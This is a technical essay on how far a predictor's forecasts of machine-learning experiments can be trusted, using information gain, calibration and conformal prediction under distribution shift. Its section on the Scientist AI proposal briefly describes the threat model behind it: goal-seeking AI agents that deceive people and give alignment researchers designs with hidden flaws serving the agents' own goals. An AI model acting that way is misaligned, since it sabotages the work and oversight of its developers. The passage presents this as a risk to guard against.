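# How far predictions can be trusted for the experiments that would teach the most

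## The problem: using predictions in place of experiments

In machine-learning research, outcome prediction means forecasting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Researchers learn how to train AI systems mostly by experimenting. They change the training data, the objective or the optimizer, train a model, and measure the difference. A trial can take days on expensive chips, while thinking of a new one takes almost no time or money. A model that forecast the results well would let a group skip most of its trials, and some plans for AI alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) rely on such a model.

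Suppose a research group has a list of 2,000 possible training experiments and money for 100. It also has a predictor, a learned model that gives probabilities or estimates for the outcomes of experiments nobody has run. The predictor returns a forecast for every experiment on the list, most with high stated confidence. The group could run 100 experiments and treat the forecasts for the other 1,900 as results, but it is hard to know how many of those forecasts can be trusted enough to use this way.

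The group is invented, but real groups face the same shortage. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiment records, each describing an experiment and its measured outcome. The experiments took 171,862 hours of computation on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 65 hours each. At that average, the group would need some 6,500 chip-hours for 100 experiments and 130,000 for the full list. Computation varied widely between types of experiment. Pretraining experiments on a very small language model took about 18 chip-hours each, while experiments in which a larger model learned to write code by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took about 407. There were only 149 records of the reinforcement learning experiments, compared with 480 of the pretraining ones, so a predictor that learns from such records has fewer examples of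 the experiments where a forecast would save the most computation.

*TasteVal* (2026) argues that a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome need not run it, and can save the computing budget for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) compared the forecasts of five leading language models with measured results in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They concluded that predictions can help decide which ideas to run first but cannot yet replace the runs. If a group uses forecasts only to rank its candidates, a bad forecast can lead it to waste a run or pass over a good idea. But if the group relies on a bad forecast instead of running the experiment, the mistake enters its records as a finding, and later work builds on it.

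### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is a prominent proposal for a predictor that researchers could trust. It would explain and predict without pursuing any goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they argue that AI systems which learn to pursue goals may end up with goals nobody intended, and may deceive people to reach them. One intended use is alignment research. If a research group asked an untrusted AI agent how to build a safe superintelligence, the agent might give them a design with a hidden flaw that served its own goals. Scientist AI would have no reason to plant such a flaw, because it would have no goals.

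The 2025 design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives the example of entering the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and getting back a probability of 0.05. An alignment researcher would instead enter statements such as that a certain change in training will make a model less likely to deceive its users.

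The system's answer is a weighted average of the probabilities that different theories give. Each theory's weight is proportional to how probable it makes the data already seen, multiplied by a starting weight that favors simpler theories. Each additional bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that the change in training reduces deception while the other gives 10%, the system should answer 50%. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, which can settle on one of several equally good explanations and then make confident predictions from it alone.

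The same weighing of theories drives the research cycle that they describe:

1. The system starts from existing data and forms a set of weighted theories.
2. It proposes experiments whose results it expects to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right.
3. People carry out or simulate the experiments, after a safety check on the proposals.
4. The results join the data, the weights change, and the cycle starts again.

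In the example, the proposed experiment is to make the change and measure deception. If deception falls, the weight of the first theory rises from 50% to 90%. If both theories had given that result a 95% chance, it would not have changed their weights, and there would have been no reason to propose the experiment.

Bengio and colleagues therefore do not ask anyone to give up experiments, though Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues state in *The Scientist AI* that the system performs none itself. The saving would come from choosing experiments well and so needing fewer turns of the cycle. But choosing experiments depends on the predictor as much as forecasting their results does. To train the part that proposes experiments, the 2025 plan samples a candidate experiment, then a theory, then an outcome that the system considers likely under that theory. From many such samples, it estimates how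 much the experiment would teach, a quantity called the expected information gain (the next section gives the formula). The estimate uses only theories the system already has. If the right one is missing, two wrong theories may both give a 95% probability to the same outcome of an experiment that would have refuted them, and the estimate will rank that experiment near the bottom.

The proposal acknowledges that this can happen. It compares the search for theories to looking for mountains in the dark with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. It would supply the system with every theory human scientists have already proposed, which guards against overlooking known theories but not unknown ones.

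The design has since changed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a Predictor that returns probabilities, an Explainer that suggests intermediate statements to reason through, and a Scaffold, ordinary code around the other two that releases or withholds each answer. They call the Predictor honest in a limited sense: its probabilities depend on its data, its starting assumptions and the range of models it can represent, and never on the effects its answer would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or if none of the hypotheses it considers is true (misspecification). They also warn that quick answers taken directly from the neural network may be brittle on cases unlike the training data. They argue that the Predictor's probabilities approach the ideal ones, meaning the best conclusions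 from the available data, as computation grows, but they leave open whether finite data contain enough information to recognize the hazards that matter.

No full Scientist AI exists yet. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project (LawZero, 2026). Fornasiere and colleagues describe a program that is still testing each component at increasing scale, so evidence about the plan has to come from theory and from existing predictors, most of them language models.

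### The basic terms

A *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a predictor assigns to the possible outcomes of an experiment. For a new learning-rate schedule, a predictor might assign 20% to a loss of accuracy, 50% to a gain of less than one point and 30% to a larger gain. Many existing studies collect less than a full distribution. Wang and colleagues, for example, have their language models return only the median predicted gain, with no indication of how far off it might be.

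*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives each of 200 training data mixtures a 70% chance of beating the baseline, about 140 should beat it. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single result cannot show whether a predictor is calibrated. A predictor may also be calibrated on one collection of forecasts but not on another.

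Uncertainty comes in two kinds, and only one of them is a reason to experiment. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the variation that remains when people repeat the same experiment. *TasteVal* identifies two sources of it in machine-learning research: programmers can correctly implement the same written description in slightly different ways, and some low-level chip routines give slightly different results on identical inputs. Because of this variation, even a forecaster who knew the true average score would mispredict individual runs. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing how the world works, and more evidence could reduce it. For example, researchers may not know whether an optimizer that helps a model of 150 million parameters also helps one a thousand times larger, and a run at the larger size would largely settle the question.

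*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to train or check a predictor and the cases it now has to forecast. Cases that are rare or absent in the earlier data are *out-of-distribution*. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a simple statistical method that forecasts a result from the most similar past records. Some of these records covered variants of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights during training. Most of the Muon records, all from other research settings, showed improvements, so the method forecast an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in a new setting called Nanochat. Performance instead got worse by 0.036. Nanochat's standard recipe already used Muon, so a similarly described change was not equivalent there.

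### Uncertain and unreliable

A predictor that puts 50% on each of many yes-or-no outcomes, and is right about half of them, is uncertain and perfectly reliable. Its forecasts save the group no experiments, but they do no damage either, because anyone who reads "50%" knows that the question is open. The predictor to worry about gives 95% to claims that hold far less often. It looks more useful, and a group short of money will be tempted to rely on it. (A predictor that gives 50% to claims that nearly always hold is unreliable as well, though the price of that error is only some unnecessary runs.)

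A predictor can be badly overconfident about unfamiliar experiments and still look reliable overall. Suppose it gives 95% probability to one claim about each of the 2,000 experiments. For the 1,800 that resemble past work, 95% of the claims are true. The other 200 involve a new training method, and only 60% of the claims about them are true. That makes 90 false claims about the familiar experiments and 80 about the unfamiliar ones, so nearly half the errors are in a tenth of the list. Yet 91.5% of all the claims are true, which does not look alarming next to the predicted 95%.

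If the group used its entire budget on 100 experiments drawn at random, it would expect to find eight or nine false claims, compared with five if the predictor were well calibrated. A well-calibrated predictor would produce that many by chance about one time in ten. Running just 20 of the 200 unfamiliar experiments would reveal the problem clearly, because about eight claims would be false where the stated confidence implies one. But the group would have to know which experiments are unfamiliar, and it can't tell from the predictor's confidence, which is 95% for every experiment.

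### The argument

The doubt about replacing experiments with predictions can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. The most instructive experiments are those whose outcome present evidence does not settle.
2. They lie where the predictor has little relevant data.
3. There its stated uncertainty is least trustworthy.
4. So predictions cannot replace running them, and the number of real runs needed is not small.

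The group's plan can work even though instructive experiments have open outcomes. If the predictor put a probability near 50% on every open question and was right to be confident about the rest, the group would run the open experiments, skip the others, and do very well as long as there were 100 or fewer open ones. The plan is in danger when relevant data is scarce and the predictor's confidence is untrustworthy, because some open questions then get a probability of 95% and the group skips those experiments.

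Each step could be false or only partly true. An outcome may be uncertain only because the experiment is noisy, in which case running it teaches little. A question can also be open when data is plentiful, since two theories can agree on many past results and disagree about the next one. And a predictor may have relevant information that is not in its experiment records. In the Muon case, a language model with no access to the records forecast a loss of 0.035, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured, while the method that relied on similar past records got the direction wrong.

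The Scientist AI design aims to prevent untrustworthy confidence away from the data by averaging over every plausible theory, so that confidence falls where the theories disagree. Existing predictors give some reason for concern. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports how well several methods forecast the course of training runs, on a scale where assuming that the last measured value will persist scores zero. A predictor trained on past runs scored 0.675 on pretraining and fine-tuning runs but −0.311 on reinforcement-learning runs. Some of the drop probably reflects how hard reinforcement-learning runs are to forecast, since fitting a standard curve to each run, with no learning from past runs, also fell from 0.437 to 0.037. But the curve fit was still roughly as accurate as assuming no change, while the trained predictor was much less accurate. These scores measure the accuracy of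 the forecasts, not whether the predictor's stated uncertainty grew along with its errors. A predictor whose uncertainty did grow would still be safe to use.

The last step goes further than the three before it, which give a reason to run some experiments but don't establish how many. That number depends on how much one real result reveals about similar experiments. If the 200 unfamiliar experiments in the example all depend on one mechanism, a few runs might correct the forecasts for the whole group. If each depends on its own particulars, running even half of them would use the entire budget of 100 and leave no runs to check the familiar ones.

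## What makes an experiment informative

The first two steps of the argument are that the most instructive experiments have open outcomes, and that they are in areas where the predictor has little relevant data. Testing these claims requires a measure of how much an experiment would teach that can be computed before anyone runs it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built the standard measure from Claude Shannon's theory of information. He intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

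The measure starts from *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a set of possibilities, entropy is the average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely theories carry 1 bit of uncertainty, two theories at 90% and 10% carry 0.47 bits, and certainty carries none. Let θ stand for the unknown that researchers want to learn about (which theory is right, say), x for the design of an experiment, y for its outcome and H for entropy. The expected information gain is then

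gain(x) = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ | y, x)

Here H(θ) is the present uncertainty about θ, and H(θ | y, x) is the uncertainty that would remain after outcome y. Because y is not yet known, the average covers all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under the model. Mathematicians call this quantity the *mutual information* between y and θ, because knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about y by the same amount.

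In the earlier example, two equally weighted theories implied a 90% and a 10% chance that a change in training would reduce deception. Either result would raise one theory's weight to 90% and lower the other's to 10%. That would cut the uncertainty about which theory is right from 1 bit to 0.47, an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

### Disagreement among hypotheses

The same number follows from the predictions alone, in three steps:

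1. The expected gain equals the average of log2 of p(θ | y, x) / p(θ), the factor by which the outcome changes the probability of the true hypothesis.
2. By Bayes' rule, that factor equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). The numerator is one hypothesis's prediction for the outcome, and the denominator is the average of all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their present probabilities.
3. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and averaging each of them gives an entropy with a minus sign.

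The result is

gain(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | θ, x)

or the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction. The table applies it to two equally likely theories and a yes-or-no outcome.

| Theory A's forecast | Theory B's forecast | Entropy of averaged forecast (bits) | Average entropy of the two forecasts (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
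| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gain is zero whenever the theories make the same forecast, however sure or unsure that forecast is. It is large when each theory is confident and they contradict each other. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, therefore describe the measure as disagreement. Their name for choosing data this way, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), is still used. They also preferred the form based on predictions because it needs only the present beliefs. Lindley's form requires a separate update of beliefs for every possible outcome of every candidate experiment, or 20,000 updates for 2,000 experiments with ten outcomes each.

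It also proves part of the argument's first step. When an experiment has a limited number of possible outcomes, entropy can't be negative, so the gain can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If a predictor gives 95% to one of two outcomes, the experiment can yield at most 0.29 bits on average, and at 99% the limit is 0.08 bits. At 100% the limit is zero, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) note in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that nobody would need to run such an experiment. An experiment can therefore be informative only if its outcome is uncertain under the predictor's own probabilities, though the last row of the table shows that this uncertainty isn't enough to make it informative.

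### Fitting a straight line

The second step, about scarce data, needs a model in which distance from the data is well defined. Suppose the true relationship between x and y is a straight line, and researchers have measured y at 100 points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. Each measurement includes random noise with a known variance σ². The researchers fit a line, with no prior preference among lines, and have money for one more measurement.

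Their uncertainty about the height of the line at x has a variance s². Noise adds to that uncertainty, so their prediction for a new measurement has variance s² + σ². If they knew the line exactly, only σ² would remain. The entropy of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with variance v is ½ log2(2πe·v), and subtracting one entropy from the other gives

gain(x) = ½ log2(1 + s²/σ²)

For these 100 points, the standard formula for a fitted line gives

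s²/σ² = 1/100 + (x − 0.5)² / 8.33

The term 1/100 comes from uncertainty about the line's overall height, which 100 measurements have made small. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope. A small error in the slope hardly matters near the middle of the data but grows with distance, as when someone extends a short pencil line across a large sheet of paper. (The 8.33 is the sum of the squared distances of the 100 points from their midpoint.)

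| Place of the new measurement | s²/σ² | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| x = 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| x = 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| x = 3 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| x = 10 | 10.84 | 1.78 |

A measurement at x = 3 is nearly 60 times as informative as one at x = 0.5. A new measurement depends on the slope and the overall height only through the line's height at that point, so the table also gives the information gained about the whole line.

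Measuring at x = 3 also helps to predict the line's height at points closer to the origin. It provides 0.33 bits about the height at x = 1, because it constrains the slope. The researchers would need about 14 measurements at x = 1 itself to learn as much. At x = 0.5 the slope hardly matters, and a measurement there provides 0.007 bits about the height, compared with 0.004 from a measurement at x = 3.

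If the line is the right model, an experiment is more valuable the farther it is from the data, as the second step of the argument requires. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, warned that the main weakness of such measures of an experiment's value may be that they assume the right hypothesis is among those considered. Even when the model is correct, an experiment farther from the data is not always more valuable.

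### Outcomes that are open because of noise

Some outcomes stay unpredictable however much anyone knows. Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, whose labels were largely random. Maximum entropy sampling, one of the methods they compared, picks the point with the least predictable label. It performed poorly there because it does not distinguish uncertainty about the right hypothesis from noise in the observations. BALD, another of the methods, subtracts the uncertainty about the label that would remain under each hypothesis, and it did not have this problem. On many real datasets the two methods did about equally well, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

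Training experiments can be so noisy that their results are hard to predict yet provide little information. Suppose the final score of a reinforcement-learning run varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 3 points, and two equally likely theories predict average scores half a point apart. Nobody could reliably forecast a single run's score to within a point, yet that run would provide only about 0.005 bits of information about which theory is right. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 points and provide more than a third of a bit. Wang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments took 407 chip-hours on average, so 100 runs of that size would take about 40,700 chip-hours.

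A predictor that reports only one overall uncertainty for each experiment can't distinguish these cases. If the research group used its 100 runs on the experiments with forecasts closest to 50%, it might get many results that a rerun would reverse.

### Remote experiments that answer no question

In the line example, a result at x = 3 carries over to x = 1 because one slope governs both. A more flexible model may not connect the two points. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give an example with a Gaussian process, a model that allows almost any smooth curve and assumes only that nearby points have similar values. Suppose researchers care about the curve between 0 and 1 but measure it at M widely spaced points, the nearest at distance M and the farthest at M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve grows without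 limit, while the information gained about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks toward zero.

In their model, before any data are collected, one measurement at x = 3 gives half a bit of information about the curve's height at that point, but only about 0.0001 bits about its height at x = 1, compared with 0.33 bits for the straight line. How much a remote experiment teaches about the cases of interest therefore depends on how much those cases have in common with it, which researchers may not know.

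Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to count only the useful part. Their *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG) requires researchers to specify a distribution of target cases x\*, the ones whose outcomes y\* they want to predict:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of the expected information gain about y\* from running x

They compared EPIG with BALD and random selection on a simple task of sorting points in a plane into two classes, with a budget of 50 labels and up to 100,000 points to choose from. BALD did far worse than random selection. It kept choosing points at the extreme edges, whose labels provided a lot of information about the model's parameters but little about typical points. A larger pool made BALD less accurate, even though every point came from the same distribution, because larger pools contain more extreme points. EPIG handled the large pool well. Its advantage was also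 clear when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024) reports that, in follow-up experiments, EPIG beat random selection in cases where BALD did not.

The longer the research group's list, the greater the risk of choosing experiments irrelevant to its goal would be. An AI system can easily propose 200,000 experiments instead of 2,000, and the longer list will contain stranger ones. If a predictor ranks them by how much they would teach about everything, the group may end up training a tiny model on shuffled text with an optimizer nobody uses. The outcome of that experiment is uncertain and data on it is scarce, but the group might learn nothing from it about how to make a capable model honest.

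There is a case against narrowing the target. MacKay considers it distinctive of Lindley's approach that the choice of experiment does not depend on later tests or decisions. Houlsby and colleagues note that researchers may not know in advance which cases they will face. Basic research often pays off on questions that nobody had asked when it began, so a group that fixed its target cases too early would undervalue it. The target is also hard to specify in alignment research because the cases that matter most may be future systems unlike anything in the present pool of experiments. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG still worked well when they drew the target cases from the pool itself, but that remedy depends on how well the pool represents the cases that matter.

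Even with a well-chosen target, the most informative experiment may not be the most useful. *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth, 2025) points out that mutual information counts every bit equally, whatever its practical consequences. In one example, a search for a hidden source on a line, the measurement with the highest information gain was at the center, but it left two separate locations plausible. Under the paper's alternative, which accounts for how far off an estimate might be, the best measurement was to one side, and it mostly narrowed the search to a single region. Similarly, a bit about whether a model deceives its users may matter far more than a bit about its training speed, and researchers have to make that judgment themselves.

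### Crucial experiments on familiar ground

Some of the most informative experiments are ordinary. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist studying how a drug slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Models of these two mechanisms can fit the first measurements equally well, but they predict different reaction rates once the scientist adds a large amount of substrate.

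Suppose the dose of the drug is one that would halve the maximum rate if the drug attached elsewhere. At a low concentration of the molecule (a tenth of the level at which the enzyme would run at half speed without the drug), textbook equations for the two models predict 4.8% and 4.5% of the maximum rate, which a noisy measurement could hardly tell apart. At a hundred times that concentration, they predict 83% and 45%. Moving further from the existing data helps only where the models' predictions differ. Raising the drug dose a hundredfold instead would take the experiment just as far from those data, but both models would then predict about 0.1%.

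Yuh and colleagues divide the expected gain into information about which model is right and information about the numbers within each model, such as a maximum rate. In the line example, all of the gain is about numbers because the researchers already know that the model is a line. On two sets of simulated scientific tasks, choosing experiments by the sum of both kinds gave a lower final prediction error than using either alone or choosing at random, although on one set the other methods nearly caught up. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes an earlier laboratory robot called Adam, which worked with competing hypotheses about the functions of genes in yeast, an already well-studied organism. Adam selected experiments to discriminate among the hypotheses, carried them out and revised the hypotheses' probabilities.

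The enzyme experiment still leaves the tested range in one variable, but a control experiment need not leave it at all. Suppose that 60 past runs removed deceptive dialogues from the training data, shrinking it by 30% each time, and that the resulting models deceived less. The content of the dialogues may have mattered, or less training of any kind may have the same effect. Another run of the same sort would not help, because both theories predict the same result. A control that removes a random 30% of the data could help distinguish them. If the content theory gives a 10% chance that deception falls in the control and the quantity theory gives 90%, the control provides 0.53 bits of information.

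Each part of the control is routine. A predictor that relied on similarity to past records would find 60 close matches, nearly all showing less deception, and forecast the same result with high confidence. A predictor that considered both theories would put the probability at 50%, which makes the control worth running. The past records provide almost no evidence about which theory is right, because the content and the quantity of the data always changed together.

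### Replications that overturn a result

A replication is the least novel kind of experiment. Suppose a predictor gives an accepted finding a 95% chance of being true, and a replication would succeed 90% of the time if the finding is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The replication's expected information gain is 0.12 bits, compared with 0.53 bits if the predictor had given the finding a 50% chance. At 99.9% confidence, the expected gain falls to 0.0025 bits, and the replication drops to the bottom of the group's list.

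If someone runs the replication anyway and it fails, the predictor's confidence falls from 95% to 68%. Uncertainty rises from 0.29 to 0.91 bits, so by the drop in entropy, the result counts as a loss of information. The related Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the result moved the predictor's beliefs, whether toward certainty or away from it. It is 0.53 bits for a failed replication and 0.05 for a successful one. Averaged over possible outcomes, both measures give the same expected gain of 0.12 bits, but only the divergence ranks the failure as more informative than the success.

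The low expected gain is correct if 95% is the right confidence. In that case the money is better spent elsewhere, and an overturned result would be a rare piece of luck. But suppose the finding rests on 50 records that all used the same faulty evaluation script, so that together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. If a fair reading of that evidence would give the finding 50%, an independent replication has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. The overconfident predictor underestimates this gain more than fourfold, which makes the experiment that would correct its overconfidence look not worth running.

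The argument's first step concerns outcomes that the *evidence* leaves open, whereas every ranking by expected information gain uses the predictor's probabilities.

### Novel, poorly covered and informative

An experiment is novel if its description differs from past ones, for example because it uses a new optimizer, a larger model or an untried kind of data. It is poorly covered if little independent evidence bears on its outcome. Poor coverage is more closely tied to informativeness than novelty is. For a single unknown quantity, measured with the same noise each time and no prior knowledge, the second measurement provides 0.5 bits of information and the hundred-and-first provides 0.007. Within a correct model, evidence on a question reduces, on average, how much more evidence of the same kind can teach, although a surprising result such as a failed replication can increase it. The control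 and the replication fit this rule if one counts the evidence that bears on them rather than the records that resemble them.

An experiment's novelty is a rough guide to how poorly existing records cover it. When researchers begin to use a new training method, nearly every question about it has few relevant records, so the novel experiments and the poorly covered ones will largely be the same. In a dispute about why an established method works, the two groups may hardly overlap. A novel experiment can also be uninformative. If a well-tested law covers a new case, as the line would if researchers already knew its slope precisely, they can predict the outcome of a distant experiment and will learn little from running it.

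The argument's second step therefore holds when "little relevant data" means little independent evidence on the question, but not for unfamiliar settings in general. If the research group ignored this difference and reserved all 100 runs for experiments that look unlike past work, it would never run the control or the replication. A predictor that bases its uncertainty estimates on similarity to past records would give the group no reason to reconsider.

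## Why calibration on familiar cases does not carry over to new ones

Before relying on a predictor's probabilities, a research group can check them by holding some past experiments back from training, having the predictor forecast their results, and comparing the forecasts with the measured results. According to the third step of the argument, a predictor can pass this check and still give untrustworthy uncertainty estimates for experiments unlike the past ones.

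### What an average can hide

For claims that turn out true or false, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define a predictor as calibrated if, for every probability p,

Pr(claim is true | stated probability is p) = p

The left side is a frequency in one population of cases. For numerical forecasts, the matching property is *coverage*, which means that 90% of measured results should fall inside the predictor's 90% intervals.

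Average coverage is measured over a whole population of experiments, and subgroup coverage over one part of it, such as all reinforcement-learning runs. Coverage for a single case is much stricter. It requires that 90% of the results from many repeated runs of the same exact experiment fall inside that experiment's interval.

In the earlier example of 2,000 claims, overconfidence about unfamiliar experiments slightly lowered the overall success rate, but such overconfidence can also leave the average unchanged. Suppose the group checks its predictor on 1,000 held-out experiments, only 20 of which resemble the new training method it wants to study.

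| Held-out experiments | Number | Results inside the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble the new setting | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All others | 980 | 890 | 90.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The total is exactly right because an excess of 0.8 percentage points among the 980 familiar experiments offsets a shortfall of 40 points among the other 20. Checking 10,000 experiments in the same proportions would not help, because the total would still be 90%.

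Researchers usually summarize calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which has the same weakness. They sort forecasts into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. An ECE of zero is perfect, and 0.10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated answers to 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, about half of them correct. An estimator that gave every answer 50% confidence had an ECE of zero, even though its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

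Something similar happened to a real model. Finlay and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and one variant stated its confidence before answering. On held-out mathematics problems, this variant had an ECE of 0.023. But its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, so it was probably giving nearly the same number every time, close to its accuracy of 83%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 5% right and its ECE was 0.756.

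Calibration carries over to a new mixture of experiments if it holds for each kind of experiment in the mixture. If the intervals covered 90% of the results for both kinds of experiment in the table, they would cover 90% in any combination of the two. The group would therefore like a guarantee for each kind of experiment, or even for each experiment.

### Guarantees for populations and for single cases

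*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns any predictor's forecasts into intervals with guaranteed average coverage. With 1,000 held-out experiments, a simple version has three steps:

1. Compute the size of the predictor's error on each held-out experiment.
2. Sort the errors and take the 901st smallest. Suppose it is 2.4 points.
3. For a new experiment, report the forecast plus or minus 2.4 points.

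If the new experiment comes from the same population as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st smallest held-out error is then 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This holds even for a bad predictor, though its intervals will be wide. It does require the experiments to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when old and new cases are drawn at random from one pool.

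This guarantee holds only on average over new experiments. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note that many users want predictions that are valid for a given individual, but that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the population. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), Vovk and colleagues proved that when cases are described by continuous quantities, any method with such a guarantee must give predictions that exclude practically nothing.

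The learning rate, for example, which sets the size of each training update, can take any value on a continuous scale, so the past data almost certainly contain no run at exactly the new value. Those data cannot rule out a drastic change in results at that value and nowhere else. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every value, however results depend on the learning rate, must therefore give an interval that includes almost any result.

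Researchers assume that similar experiments have similar results, which lets them infer a good deal about a single experiment from others like it. But they have to know which experiments count as similar, and that is hardest to know when the training method is new.

A guarantee for a subgroup is possible if the group defines it in advance and has results from it. With only the 20 unfamiliar experiments, conformal prediction would use the 19th smallest error. Coverage for further experiments of the same kind would then average 90.5%. It would depend heavily on which 20 the group happened to have, and there is about a 7% chance that the resulting intervals would cover less than 80% of future results. (A later section discusses how many real runs such checks need.)

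### Giving old cases new weights

The group could also use all 1,000 held-out results but count the relevant ones more heavily. Each case x is weighted by its *density ratio*, w(x), which is how common such cases are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. Suppose half of the new experiments resemble the 20 unfamiliar ones, which were 2% of the old data. Each of the 20 then gets a weight of 50/2 = 25, and each of the other 980 gets 50/98, or about 0.51. The reweighted coverage is 70.4%, so the group would at least discover the problem.

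The reweighted estimate relies mostly on 20 results, which makes it less precise. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights sum to Σw = 20 × 25 + 980 × 0.51 = 1,000, and their squares sum to Σw² = 20 × 625 + 980 × 0.26 = 12,755. Dividing 1,000² by 12,755 gives 78, so the 1,000 checks estimate coverage about as precisely as 78 checks from the new setting would. At a coverage near 90%, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points with 78 checks, compared with about 1 point with 1,000.

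| Share of new experiments that resemble the 20 | Coverage of the old 90% intervals | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.0% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 86.7% | 754 |
| 50% | 70.4% | 78 |
| 90% | 54.1% | 25 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 20 |

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built these weights into conformal prediction. Instead of the 901st smallest error, their method finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. It restores the guarantee of average coverage in the new setting under three assumptions:

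- An experiment with a given description has the same distribution of outcomes in both settings. Only the mix of experiments changes, which is what *covariate shift* means.
- Every kind of experiment in the new setting also had some chance of appearing in the old one.
- Researchers know the density ratio. In practice, they may be able to estimate it accurately from many new cases whose outcomes nobody has measured.

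Researchers tested weighted prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise that airfoils make, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of test cases from the same population. Coverage fell to 82.2% when the researchers resampled the test cases to change the mix of two variables, the frequency of the sound and the thickness of the layer of slowed air along the airfoil's surface. Weighting by the true density ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%, though it varied more from split to split because the effective sample was smaller. The test favored the method because the researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew the ratio, and because every shifted case came from the original data.

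The third assumption may be the easiest for the research group to meet, because an AI system can write thousands of experiment descriptions without running any of them. The first assumption fails whenever a description omits something important, such as the fact that Nanochat's standard recipe already contained Muon.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet when a training method is new. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates it as a condition of the theorem that the held-out cases must come from a distribution that covers the new one. If 5% of new experiments are of a kind that could not have appeared before, their density ratio is undefined, and there are no old errors from which to estimate theirs. Reweighting can then correct the intervals for at most the other 95%.

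The weighted method does widen its intervals when the old and new settings overlap little. Each experiment's weight is an estimate of how many times as common its kind is in the new setting as in the old. Since the new experiment's error is unknown, the calculation treats it as infinite and includes it with that experiment's weight. If this is more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. With 1,000 held-out experiments whose weights add up to 1,000, that happens when the new experiment's weight is above about 111. An infinite interval won't mislead anyone, but a weight estimated far too low could, because it would make the interval look reassuringly narrow.

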